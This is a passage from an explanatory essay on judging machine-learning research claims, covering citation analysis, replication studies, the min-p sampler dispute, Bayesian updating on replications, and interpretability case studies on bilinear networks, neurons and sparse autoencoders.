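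A reader can spend the last ten minutes on the papers that cite the most important of that dozen, because a reply to a critique will cite the critique but may not cite the original preprint. The original list is still needed, since papers on the same question don't always cite each other. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that at least five groups took up the introspection question within months and cited Lindsey rather than each other. A reader who had found one of them and followed its references could have missed the others. The paper takes this as a sign that the investigations were independent, but that conclusion is hasty because groups that don't cite each other can still share a model or a method.

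A coding agent can shorten the first pass to a few minutes by downloading the papers and printing every sentence that refers to the preprint. This is better than having it judge from the abstracts. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) tested whether eight open language models could identify why one paper cited another. All eight did better with the citing sentence than with only abstracts or author lists. The best scores were 0.62 on a test with six possible reasons and 0.76 on one with three, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare reasons count as much as common ones. The models were small, and the best current ones would probably do better. But a person can read 70 printed sentences in ten minutes, so there's little reason to leave the decision to the model.

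### When nothing cites the preprint yet

If nobody has cited a preprint three weeks after its release, that is almost no evidence about whether its claims are true. Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody publicly refutes a false claim within three weeks, and a 0.5% chance that somebody wrongly "refutes" a true one. The absence of a refutation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.995/0.98, or about 1.02, in favor of the claim, so a claim with a probability of 0.30 stays at about 0.30.

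After two years, the chances might be 40% and 5% for a claim that many people have tried to build on. The ratio is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and the probability of the same claim rises to 0.40. These inputs are invented, and the second pair only makes sense if people were testing the claim. A preprint that nobody has used in two years may have had no more scrutiny than one posted last month. The number of people in a position to notice a problem matters more than the preprint's age, and the "uses its method" row is the best available indication of that number.

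Tests of even a famous claim can take months to appear. The introspection preprint came from a leading AI company and got a lot of attention. Vogel and Godet posted their tests within about two months, but *Latent Introspection* dates from February 2026, four months after the web version, and several of the other papers came out between March and August. An ordinary preprint can easily go six months without a published test.

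Meanwhile, the preprint's references, or a search for the same idea under older names, may lead to earlier tests of something very similar. The repository may already have issues to read, and the reader can run a small experiment in an afternoon. Both indexes can send an email when a new citation appears.

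## Where citations mislead

Researchers may cite a paper because it started the topic, because a referee asked for it, or because it supports a sentence they had already written. A long list of citing papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many researchers checked a claim and agreed with it. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, a paper on how the US National Institutes of Health judges grant applications, argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work.

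A paper can be heavily cited without anyone having repeated its experiment. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* looked for replications of 89 highly cited medical studies and found suitable ones for only 24.

### Citations before and after a failed replication

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares citation counts with the results of three large replication projects. The 80 papers it covers came from leading journals in psychology and economics and from *Nature* and *Science*, and half of them had failed to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap stayed about the same after the projects published their results.

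They also looked at how later papers cited the findings that failed to replicate. Only 12% mentioned the failed replication or said the evidence was mixed. The figure was 15% for the *Nature* and *Science* papers, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's explanation for the pattern is that referees and editors go easier on interesting results. Before the replications, researchers bet on which findings would hold up, and the bets were fairly accurate. Referees or editors presumably had doubts about the weak results too, and let the papers through because they were interesting. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they can't test this because they never saw the papers that journals rejected. The pattern could also arise without any leniency. Surprising claims attract attention and are less likely to be true to begin with, so more of them will turn out false even if referees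 hold every paper to the same standard.

The citation gap is uncertain. It was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, which contributed only 21 papers, so a few famous failures may account for much of it. In the psychology project alone, the gap was small and could have been due to chance. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations don't predict replicability in psychology. It is safer to conclude that a high citation count is no evidence that a finding will replicate than that it is a bad sign.

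The main conflicting analysis, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), compared citations to each of 228 psychology papers before and after its failed replication came out. It estimated an average drop of 14%, from about 24 citations a year to 21, and the drop grew with time.

Both results could be right, because a paper that starts well ahead can lose 14% and still be ahead. It's unclear how much of the drop the failed replications caused, because Clark and colleagues had no successfully replicated papers for comparison. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy did, and in their data citations fell below the expected trend after the replication projects, by about nine a year for papers that failed to replicate and eight for papers that replicated. But they followed the papers for only one to four years afterwards, which may be too short to see a gradual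 decline.

Clark and colleagues also summarise smaller studies. Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) found that a handful of psychology papers received slightly fewer favourable citations and slightly more unfavourable ones after replications strongly contradicted them. Von Hippel (2022) found a decline in citations too small to distinguish from chance, and only 3% of the later citations were critical. Even on the most optimistic of these estimates, a paper that fails to replicate keeps about six-sevenths of the citations it would otherwise have had, and few of those citations are critical.

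### What happened to the number 153

Press coverage of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's paper distorted its findings. They write that papers that replicate "are cited 153 times less", which is ambiguous, but their analysis makes clear that 153 is a number of citations. Their own university, UC San Diego, announced in its press release *A New Replication Crisis* that papers that can't be replicated are cited "153 times more". The release also gave "300 times more" for *Nature* and *Science*, and "16 times more per year".

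A reader could have caught this without opening the article. If one group of papers had 153 times as many citations as the other, it wouldn't have only 16 times as many per year.

The mistake is also clear from the article's data, which contain 20,252 papers citing the 80 originals, or about 253 each. If the 40 papers that failed to replicate averaged 153 more citations than the 40 that replicated, the averages would be about 330 and 177, a bit less than twice as many. If they averaged 153 times as many, the papers that replicated would have only about three citations each, which is implausible after years in some of the best-known journals in their fields.

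The press release also said that the failures get more citations "because their findings are interesting", but the article says its results "do not provide evidence on causal relations".

Other outlets varied:

- Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, wrote that the failures were cited "over 150 times more often", and in the next sentence correctly gave the *Nature* and *Science* gap as 300 more citations. It also wrote as if 12% of the failed papers had acknowledged their own failures, when the figure is for papers that cite them.
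- Times Higher Education got the 16 a year right, but said that the gap for *Nature* and *Science* was 38 to 44 a year. In the article those are the two journals' impact factors, meaning roughly how many citations a year their average paper gets.
- Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* had it right in the title.

### Misquotation and missing criticism

Researchers sometimes cite papers that don't support their claims. The newest meta-analysis of this problem, by Baethge and Jergas (2025), pooled 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 statements in medical papers with the sources they cited. In 16.9% of cases the source didn't support the statement, and about half of those errors were serious. The rate had not improved in recent years. It may well be different in machine learning, but there's no obvious reason for it to be near zero.

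Accurate citations can also mislead if authors choose them selectively. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief was that patients' muscle produces beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the muscle. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the idea, linked by 675 citations. Of the few papers with data that bore directly on it, four supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this group.

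Most of the other papers repeated the belief without testing it, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Greenberg counted 220,553 supportive citation paths, which are chains leading from one paper through others to a source. Someone who joined the field late would have seen what looked like a well-established fact backed by hundreds of papers, but it rested on four. It is therefore better to count experiments than papers. Thirty papers that say language models can introspect, all citing the same preprint, still rest on only one experiment.

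Open criticism is too rare to correct this impression. Catalini and colleagues (2015) examined about 760,000 citations in a leading immunology journal and classified 2.4% as negative. Lamers and colleagues (2021) searched millions of articles from all fields and found that about 0.3% of citing sentences signaled disagreement. The rate was lowest in mathematics and computer science, at 0.06%. At that rate, a preprint with 200 citing sentences would have about an 11% chance of receiving even one that signals disagreement. The search relied on specific phrases and will have missed politer objections, but a reader still can't take a lack of criticism in citing papers as a sign that nobody has any.

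Some criticism is missing from citing papers because researchers share it only in private. In the blog version of *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) recalls that after he published a refutation of several well-known papers at NeurIPS 2022, more than a dozen people wrote to him that they had failed to replicate the same work.

### Why machine learning critiques are hard to publish

Most big machine learning conferences can't attach a correction to a paper or retract it, as a journal can, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. The conferences have no standing editorial board and leave corrections to the authors. Critics can post public comments at some conferences or publish in a smaller venue, but few people see either. For example, a critique in *Distill* of an influential paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) has 2%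 as many citations as the original.

Another of their examples is Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as vectors, whose paper has nearly 14,000 citations. They report that one of the paper's two authors has publicly said the other's results weren't reproducible. To learn this, a reader would have to piece together comments scattered across the internet.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing standards and a link from each critique to the paper it criticises. They discuss three objections:

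- *Conferences already accept good critiques.* A paper questioning years of claimed progress in deep reinforcement learning even won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that such papers have a harder time in review, since many referees don't care about the work under attack and some are connected to it.
- *The track would attract nitpicking and feuds.* They would require critiques to address central claims, and would let the original authors respond.
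- *Critiques can be wrong too.* In one case, researchers who had reported that a defence against adversarial examples didn't work later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. The proposed remedy is strict review, with the original authors taking part.

The last objection seems the most serious, because a refutation published under a conference's name would be harder to retract than a blog post.

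Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also rests partly on anecdote, and they have a stake in it because they offer one of their own critiques as an example submission.

### The min-p dispute

That critique concerns a way of choosing a language model's next word. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and a program called a sampler picks one. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, so the text becomes more varied and eventually turns to nonsense. A common sampler, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until they add up to a set share, such as 90%, and drops the rest. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p, which keeps a token $v$ only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's:

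$$P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

Suppose the top three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7% and 3%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps all three. Min-p with $p_{\text{base}} = 0.1$ sets the threshold at 8% and keeps only the first. If the top token had a probability of 10%, the threshold would fall to 1% and min-p would keep many more tokens.

The min-p paper claimed that min-p gives better and more diverse text than other samplers. ICLR 2025 chose it for an oral presentation, which about the top 1% of submissions receive, and several widely used software packages now include the method. A Stanford student then spent three months trying to improve on min-p, and came to suspect that he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to show. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence.

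| Evidence for min-p | What Schaeffer and colleagues found | How Nguyen and colleagues responded |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people | The paper left out a third of the scores, those for plain sampling. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons, and in 1 after correction for the number of tests | Added the missing scores and ran a second study |
| School maths problems | With equal tuning, min-p did no better than other samplers. With a different prompt format, it did better on 2 of 12 models | Kept their comparisons at fixed temperatures, which they say reflects common practice |
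| Scores from an AI judge | The paper gave the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01, not 50.14) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07, not 50.43) | Now give 50.43 for top-p |
| Adoption | The claim of 54,000 code repositories came from searching GitHub for "min-p" | Withdrew the figure, saying the search had produced many false positives |

The adoption figure mattered because the area chair, who oversaw the review, and three of the four referees had praised it. Schaeffer's *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (2026) calls the figure "fabricated", but a careless search is enough to explain it.

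Neither side's summary quite fits the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues originally claimed that min-p beat top-p "across all settings", based on one test that pooled every setting. Some settings had top-p at 0.1, which usually leaves only one token to choose from, so the stories come out nearly alike. People rated their diversity at about 2 out of 10, which lowered top-p's average. But in the settings that Schaeffer and colleagues chose to analyse, min-p had the highest average in all six combinations of temperature and measure, by up to 0.7 points. Most of those differences could be due to chance, so the study doesn't settle whether min-p is better.

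The two sides also disagree about what to compare. On the maths problems, one small model scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at a temperature of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.7, it scored 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p. Min-p therefore loses much less accuracy at high temperatures, but someone who wants correct answers would turn the temperature down. High temperatures are useful only if they add variety without spoiling the text.

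In their second study, Nguyen and colleagues switched to software that applies the temperature before the sampler drops any tokens, and min-p's lead at high temperatures became very large. At a temperature of 2, one min-p setting got 6.0 for quality and 7.8 for diversity, the highest diversity score in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the posted data give a diversity score of 5.8. If they are right, that setting was less diverse than plain sampling at a temperature of 1, which also scored higher for quality. The data are public, so anyone who wants to cite the result can check the score.

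Nguyen and colleagues have kept their main claim and point to outside tests that showed similar advantages, including one by the developers of a rival sampler. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that min-p may help at high temperatures and say new evidence could change their conclusions.

Meanwhile other researchers had built on the original claim. Schaeffer describes a prizewinning NeurIPS 2025 paper, "Artificial Hivemind", which found that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. "Artificial Hivemind" tried min-p as a way to increase diversity, found that 81% of pairs of answers were still very similar, and concluded that the remedy must come from training. If min-p doesn't add much diversity at the settings used, the experiment is weak evidence about samplers that do. The paper took min-p's benefits for granted, so it isn't evidence for them.

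According to Schaeffer, conferences rejected the critique several times. Referees called it unoriginal or objected to singling out one paper, and ICML 2026 sent it to an ethics review. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) now lists it among the 16 papers accepted for the new reproducibility track at NeurIPS, with an Outstanding Paper Award. This recognition came about a year and a half after the critique first appeared, and anyone who cited min-p in the meantime could easily have missed the critique.

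### References that nobody read

Some papers now cite work that doesn't exist because a language model invented the reference. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or around 1% of the conference's papers. The organisers correctly replied that wrong references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, but an author who cites a nonexistent paper may not have read the other papers cited.

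AI-written literature reviews inflate citation counts because the papers they cite are mostly real. When arXiv tightened its rules on computer science surveys in October 2025, it said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that many were little more than annotated bibliographies. A preprint can collect dozens of citations from such reviews without anyone opening it.

### Signs that a citing author checked the claim

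A citation supports a result most strongly when the citing authors reproduced the result before building on it and report the number they obtained. If they compare the original method with their own, they should have tuned both equally.

Small disagreements are also reassuring, because they show that the citing author opened the data instead of copying a number from the abstract. For example, the author might note that a table lists 7.8 where the data give 5.8.

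A citing sentence may contain details that the abstract leaves out. For the introspection preprint, a citing author might mention that the 20% success rate was for Opus 4.1 at the best layer and strength, or say how often the model claimed to detect something in control trials. The sentence's wording should be about as strong as the evidence.

It's also a good sign if the author cites the known critiques and failed replications next to the original. Errors can be a bad sign. An author who states that failed studies get "153 times more" citations almost certainly took the figure from press coverage or misread the article.

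When a reader's judgement depends heavily on a citing paper, it's worth checking whether five of its other references support the sentences that cite them. At the citation error rate found in medicine, a paper has about a 20% chance of getting two or more of the five wrong, so two errors are only mild grounds for suspicion. Four errors would be a reason to ignore what the citing paper says about the preprint and look only at the citing paper's own experiments.

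## How to weigh a replication

A replication can succeed even if the claim is false, so how much it should count depends on the ways that could have happened. Each thing the replicators did differently from the original team can rule out some of those ways.

### People, code, data, model and method

Most readers who call a replication independent mean that different people ran it. Strangers are useful because they have less reason to want the effect. In the earlier example, the claim is that a steering vector raises a model's refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 80%. If a run gives 20%, the original researchers may keep trying other layers, while strangers are more likely to report the 20%. Raff excluded papers by people he knew, and a reader can apply the same rule to other replicators by comparing author lists and workplaces.

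A replication that reruns the original code will repeat its bugs. If the code counts any answer containing "I can't" as a refusal, it will count "I can't wait to help!" as one for everyone who runs it. A team that writes its own code would probably count refusals differently and get a different rate. But new code is often only partly independent of the original. Both teams may use the same software library to add the vector, or the same coding agent, which could make the same mistake for both.

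Some replicators have to write new code because the authors released none. The NeurIPS checklist, which Trott includes in his paper, lets authors provide detailed instructions or access to a hosted model instead of code. A successful replication from instructions alone is more convincing than a successful rerun of the original code, but a failed one is harder to interpret.

Testing on new prompts can show that a result was a fluke. If the original hundred prompts happened to include many that the model was close to refusing anyway, a hundred more from the same source should bring the refusal rate down. But they won't reveal a quirk of the source. If it contains only questions, for example, the replication won't show whether the vector also works on instructions.

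Repeating an experiment on a different model shows whether the effect is peculiar to one network. It can't show whether the original number was right, because the rate could be 80% in one model and 10% in another. Outsiders often have no other way to replicate measurements of commercial models, including several that the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) covers.

A replication that uses a different method gives the best protection against an artefact, a result that comes from the way researchers measured something. In the psychology projects that Protzko and Schooler analysed, a dozen or more laboratories follow one protocol, which the original researchers or people who share their views have approved. If 23 laboratories agree, the protocol surely gives that result, but any flaw in it has affected all 23. To test a claim that a direction in a model controls refusal,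 one team could add the direction, and another could remove it and check whether the model refuses fewer harmful requests.

The textbook chapter *Replication Studies* defines a "direct replication" as a study whose methods and measures are as similar to the original's as possible. Psychologists call a replication "conceptual" if it tests the same idea with a different design. If a conceptual replication succeeds, few errors could explain both results, but if it fails, any of the differences might be the reason. It therefore makes sense to start with a direct replication and change the method once the basic result has held.

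### Do separate groups make better witnesses?

The largest test of whether independence matters comes from biomedicine. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019, *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*) collected 51,292 published claims that a drug makes a particular human gene more or less active, and compared them with data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots had measured how thousands of compounds affect cells. They counted a claim as replicated if the LINCS data showed a change in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

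The main analysis covered the 21,181 claims for which the robots' results were consistent across cell types, doses and durations. Claims that rested on a single paper matched the robots' results 19% more often than chance would predict. Those with the strongest support, about seven papers each, matched 45.5% more often than chance. So repetition does seem to help on average.

Support from several papers was a much weaker sign that a claim would replicate when the same people had written them. Danchev and colleagues studied 2,493 claims, each supported by several papers, and scored how far those papers overlapped in their authors, their methods and the earlier work they cited. The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims whose papers overlapped least in authors as for those whose papers overlapped most. The ratio was also about six for methods, and 5.5 for references. A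 widely supported claim studied only by a centralized group, in which a few people wrote most of the papers, was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

These ratios shouldn't be multiplied together, because people who work together also tend to use the same methods and read the same papers. When Danchev and colleagues put all the factors into one model, the amount of support and the dominance of a few authors accounted for most of the other effects, so the study can't show whether new people or new methods matter more.

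The same paper also has a simpler comparison. Pairs of papers about the same claim agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time when they shared an author (2,514 pairs) and 88.9% of the time when they did not (20,846 pairs), so papers with no shared author disagreed about ten times as often. The reason may be innocent, since a laboratory that uses the same cells and the same dose twice should get the same answer. But a group that almost never contradicts itself would probably have agreed with its first paper even if that paper was wrong.

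Outside laboratories might prefer to study effects that are strong and easy to obtain. Those effects would replicate anyway, so independence may not be why the claims did. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied in the robots' data, but this probably deals with only part of the problem, and they acknowledge that those data also contain errors. Either way, a claim that separate groups have confirmed is more likely to be true, so the cause matters less to someone who only wants to know what to believe.

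### Repeats inside the original paper

Authors often repeat an experiment themselves before they publish, but this does not necessarily make the effect more likely to replicate when others test it. Kunert (2016) examined 100 psychology findings that a large collaboration had tried to replicate. The original papers had already repeated 44 of these, mostly with a changed design. The collaboration replicated 29% of those findings and 41% of the others.

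The gap in the unexpected direction could easily be due to chance. But the data favoured "no benefit" over "some benefit" by a factor of nearly nine, and effects shrank by the same amount in both groups. Most of the repeated findings came from social psychology, where fewer results replicate, so Kunert also looked at that field alone and again found no benefit. The data for cognitive psychology were inconclusive.

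Kunert's explanation is that researchers with enough freedom to produce one false positive can produce three. Protzko and Schooler point out that the same pattern would appear if the original authors had a skill the replicators lacked. Their study of eminent replicators is only weak evidence against that idea.

A preprint that reports a result in five language models has tested whether the effect is specific to one of them. The five tests still share authors, and usually code and method, so together they should count for more than one independent test but much less than five.

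### Updating on a success

In the earlier illustration, one positive result from researchers with a lot of freedom left a claim at 0.53, which is odds of 1.14 before rounding. Suppose a second team now fixes its settings in advance and runs an experiment that would succeed with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the experiment succeeds,

$$1.14 \times \frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 9.1, \qquad \frac{9.1}{1 + 9.1} \approx 0.90$$

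The 0.1 is too low if both teams used the same method and the method was at fault. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is an even chance that the first result was an artefact, and that the same method would produce the artefact again with probability 0.8. If the first result was only a fluke, the second team still has a 0.1 chance of a false positive. The chance of a success when the claim is false is then

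$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 0.8/0.45, or about 1.8. The odds become 2.03, and the claim rises only to 0.67.

For three successes, it's tempting to multiply by 1.8 three times, which would give about 0.87. That would be wrong, because if there is an artefact, all three teams are exposed to it. The chance of three successes is $0.8^3 = 0.512$ if the claim is true. If it is false, the chance is

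$$0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.257$$

The ratio is therefore only about 2, and the claim reaches 0.70.

| Successful replications | Probability if they can't share the artefact | Probability if they might |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.70 |

The first one or two successful replications all but rule out a fluke. After that, either the claim is true or the method produces an artefact, and repeating the same method can't distinguish the two. One successful replication using a method that wouldn't produce the same artefact would raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.70 to 0.95.

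These inputs are invented, and the ceiling depends most on the assumed even chance of an artefact. If that chance were one in ten, the ceiling would be 0.92. A reader who hears that five groups have replicated a claim should ask how likely an artefact was in the first place, and whether any of the five would have noticed it.

### Updating on a failure

For a failure, the reader uses the chances of failing. The experiment above would fail with probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, so

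$$1.14 \times \frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 0.25, \qquad \frac{0.25}{1 + 0.25} \approx 0.20$$

Now suppose the team could afford only a reduced version, which would detect a true effect 30% of the time. It would fail with probability 0.7 even if the claim is true:

$$1.14 \times \frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.89, \qquad \frac{0.89}{1 + 0.89} \approx 0.47$$

Both teams would report that the claim "failed to replicate", but one report should lower a reader's confidence in the claim from 0.53 to 0.20, while the other should barely change it.

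A successful replication and a failed one don't cancel out. If two full-size replications use separate methods and one succeeds while the other fails, their likelihood ratios multiply to $8 \times 0.22 \approx 1.8$, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.67. This happens because, with these inputs, a replication misses a true effect twice as often as it finds a false one.

A reader should check whether a failed replication used the same model as the original paper before becoming much less confident in the paper's claim. A failure in a Llama model hardly counts against a claim about Claude Opus 4.1.

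The scale of the experiment matters just as much. One replicator's page on Hugging Face concerns a method for matching pictures of a place taken from different viewpoints. The original paper reported that the top match was right 18% of the time on data the system hadn't trained on, and the replicator's verdict is that this "does not reproduce at reduced scale". Anyone who repeats the verdict should include the words "at reduced scale". A positive control, meaning a run of the same setup on an effect that everyone accepts, helps show whether a small experiment could have detected the effect being tested. If a small steering experiment can't reproduce a well-known steering effect, its failure to reproduce a new one is only weak evidence against the new one.

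Two teams may also measure different things under the same name. One might count refusals by searching for key phrases, while the other uses an AI judge. In introspection experiments, a team that requires the model to name the right concept will report a lower rate than one that counts every "yes" answer. If both teams saved the model's answers, anyone can score both sets the same way and see whether the results still differ.

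Finally, it matters whether the replicators consulted the original authors. Raff had much more success replicating papers whose authors answered him. But authors can also dismiss any failed replication by complaining that nobody followed their advice, and psychologists have tested that complaint. Center for Open Science's *Replications of Replications* (2020) describes a project that redid ten failed replications whose plans the original authors had reservations about. The new teams revised the plans with expert advice, had them peer reviewed before collecting data, and tested a median of about 1,280 people per finding, compared with 76 in the original studies.

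The median effect, as a correlation, was 0.05 in replications with the revised plans, 0.04 in those with the old plans, and 0.37 in the original studies. Hans IJzerman, one of the project's researchers, cautioned that these ten findings had already failed to replicate once and may have been beyond help, so the project doesn't show that expertise is useless. In machine learning, an objection to a replication is often easy to check because the original authors can name the setting they think is wrong, and the replicators can change it and rerun the experiment. An objection that names no setting deserves much less weight.

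### Two replications of one paper on bilinear networks

Each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes one token at a time. Most MLPs include a step that complicates reading the weights, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Oramas and Sharkey, in *Bilinear Decomposition*, explain that the only way to learn what a ReLU gives out is to provide an input and see. A bilinear layer leaves this step out and multiplies two simple functions of the input $x$, entry by entry:

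$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Any one output of such a layer, or any weighted sum of its outputs, can be rewritten as

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. Suppose the input has two numbers and the layer computes $(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2)$. This equals $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, so we can tell without running the layer that the first number raises the output and the second lowers it. The algebra is exact, but it takes experiments to find out whether people can make sense of the patterns in a trained network.

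*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) makes several claims of that second kind. Two teams have since published replications, and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists both among its accepted papers. One, by Erlich, Ben Zion and Shashoua, won an Outstanding Paper Award. The other is by Ahmadi, Bârsan, Jelínek and Sofroni. The teams share no authors with each other or with the original paper. By contrast, the two replications of FACTER, a fairness method, on the same list both have Clara Rus as an author.

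The two teams are therefore as independent as a reader could want. But the award is for the quality of the replication, and the track also accepts replications that fail, so neither the award nor the number of teams shows that the original claims held up. A reader has to compare the two studies claim by claim. If one team confirmed a claim about images and the other a claim about language, each claim has been replicated only once.

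| Claim in the original paper | What would confirm it | What two teams using the same method could both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in an image classifier's weights are interpretable | People who don't know which class a pattern belongs to can guess it | People tend to see shapes they expect |
| A few patterns do most of the work | Accuracy hardly drops when the team removes the rest | The images may be too easy |
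| The weights reveal overfitting (memorizing the training images) | Patterns look noisier in networks that do worse on new images | A training setting may cause the noise directly |
| The weights are enough to design adversarial examples | The altered images fool the network more often than random changes of the same size | Simpler attacks might work as well |
| The weights reveal a circuit in a small language model | The circuit predicts the model's output on new text | A different circuit might predict it equally well |

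Agreement between two teams would be most persuasive on the second and fourth claims, where the result is a number and nobody has to interpret a picture. It would add least on the first, unless one team changed how people judged the patterns. Agreement is also more persuasive if each team trained new networks and wrote its own code, because two teams that downloaded the same files would have tested the same weights twice.

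### Two studies of single neurons

Sometimes a second study seems to confirm a first although neither team set out to replicate the other. A neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP layer computes on the way to its output. The standard view has been that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, which is a large part of why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued against that view in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

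Both findings make neurons look simpler than most researchers had thought, but Cammarata's is about everything a neuron does across all texts, while Anthropic's is about what it does at one moment. A neuron that responds to both French legal terms and baseball scores would count against Cammarata's estimate. But hardly any text is about both, so the neuron would almost never contribute the two concepts at once.

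The difference could be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every neuron in a model had two unrelated jobs, and each job came up on 1% of tokens, independently of the other. Both would come up on 0.01% of tokens, and at least one on 1.99%, so a neuron would be doing both jobs on about one in 200 of the tokens where it was active. Anthropic's statement would be true of that model even though Cammarata's would be false of every neuron in it.

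Cammarata's 90% claim passed an easy test, so Anthropic's result supports it only weakly. The opposite result would have been a serious problem for the claim, because neurons can't mostly have one job each if they often contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

Arora, Wu and colleagues had already tested a third statement in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, which roughly means that researchers need no more of them to account for what a model does. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched its verbs to their subjects. When a task required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small *sets* of neurons encoded the steps. A set can have a clear job even if each neuron in it has several, so this doesn't confirm the 90% figure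 either.

All three results make it more plausible that neurons are worth studying directly. A replication of Cammarata's estimate would test a narrower claim. Other researchers would draw neurons at random from the same open model, look at texts from the whole range of each neuron's activations, and count how many neurons have one main function, treating positive and negative activations separately. If they found a figure near 90%, they could then try a second model.

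## Errors that every replication can repeat

In the earlier calculation, ten successful replications left a claim at only 0.70, because all ten teams used a method that might have produced the result by itself. Researchers who study model internals can measure that risk better than most scientists can, because they can build a network that can't contain what they are looking for and check whether the method finds it anyway. Several groups have tried this, and their results are a reason not to rely on replications alone.

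### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of candidate features, too many to name by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write an explanation of each one. To score an explanation, they give it to a language model along with texts in which some words are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked words activate the feature. The explanation gets a high score if the predictions are accurate. Researchers have often taken a high average score as a sign that the autoencoder found real concepts.

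In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. At the largest size, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred. The scores then fell to about the level of guessing.

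That last control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network scrambles a given word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still learn a feature for that word. One feature from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", and the texts that activated it most were about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Its automatic explanation still began "Nouns denoting people who train others", as if the feature represented a concept.

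Anyone who repeats this scoring on a trained network will get a high average again, but the average still won't show that the network learned the features. A better measure is the range of different words that activate each feature. Heap and colleagues found that this range widens in later layers in trained networks but not in random ones.

Defenders of autoencoders have two good answers. The first is that even a random network preserves some of the structure of the text, so an autoencoder that finds this structure may be describing it correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this, and they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks. The second is that other tests have distinguished trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and Bricken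 and colleagues found that the explanation scores did distinguish the two when the networks had a single layer.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the rest. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

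| Test of the autoencoder | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation scores | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

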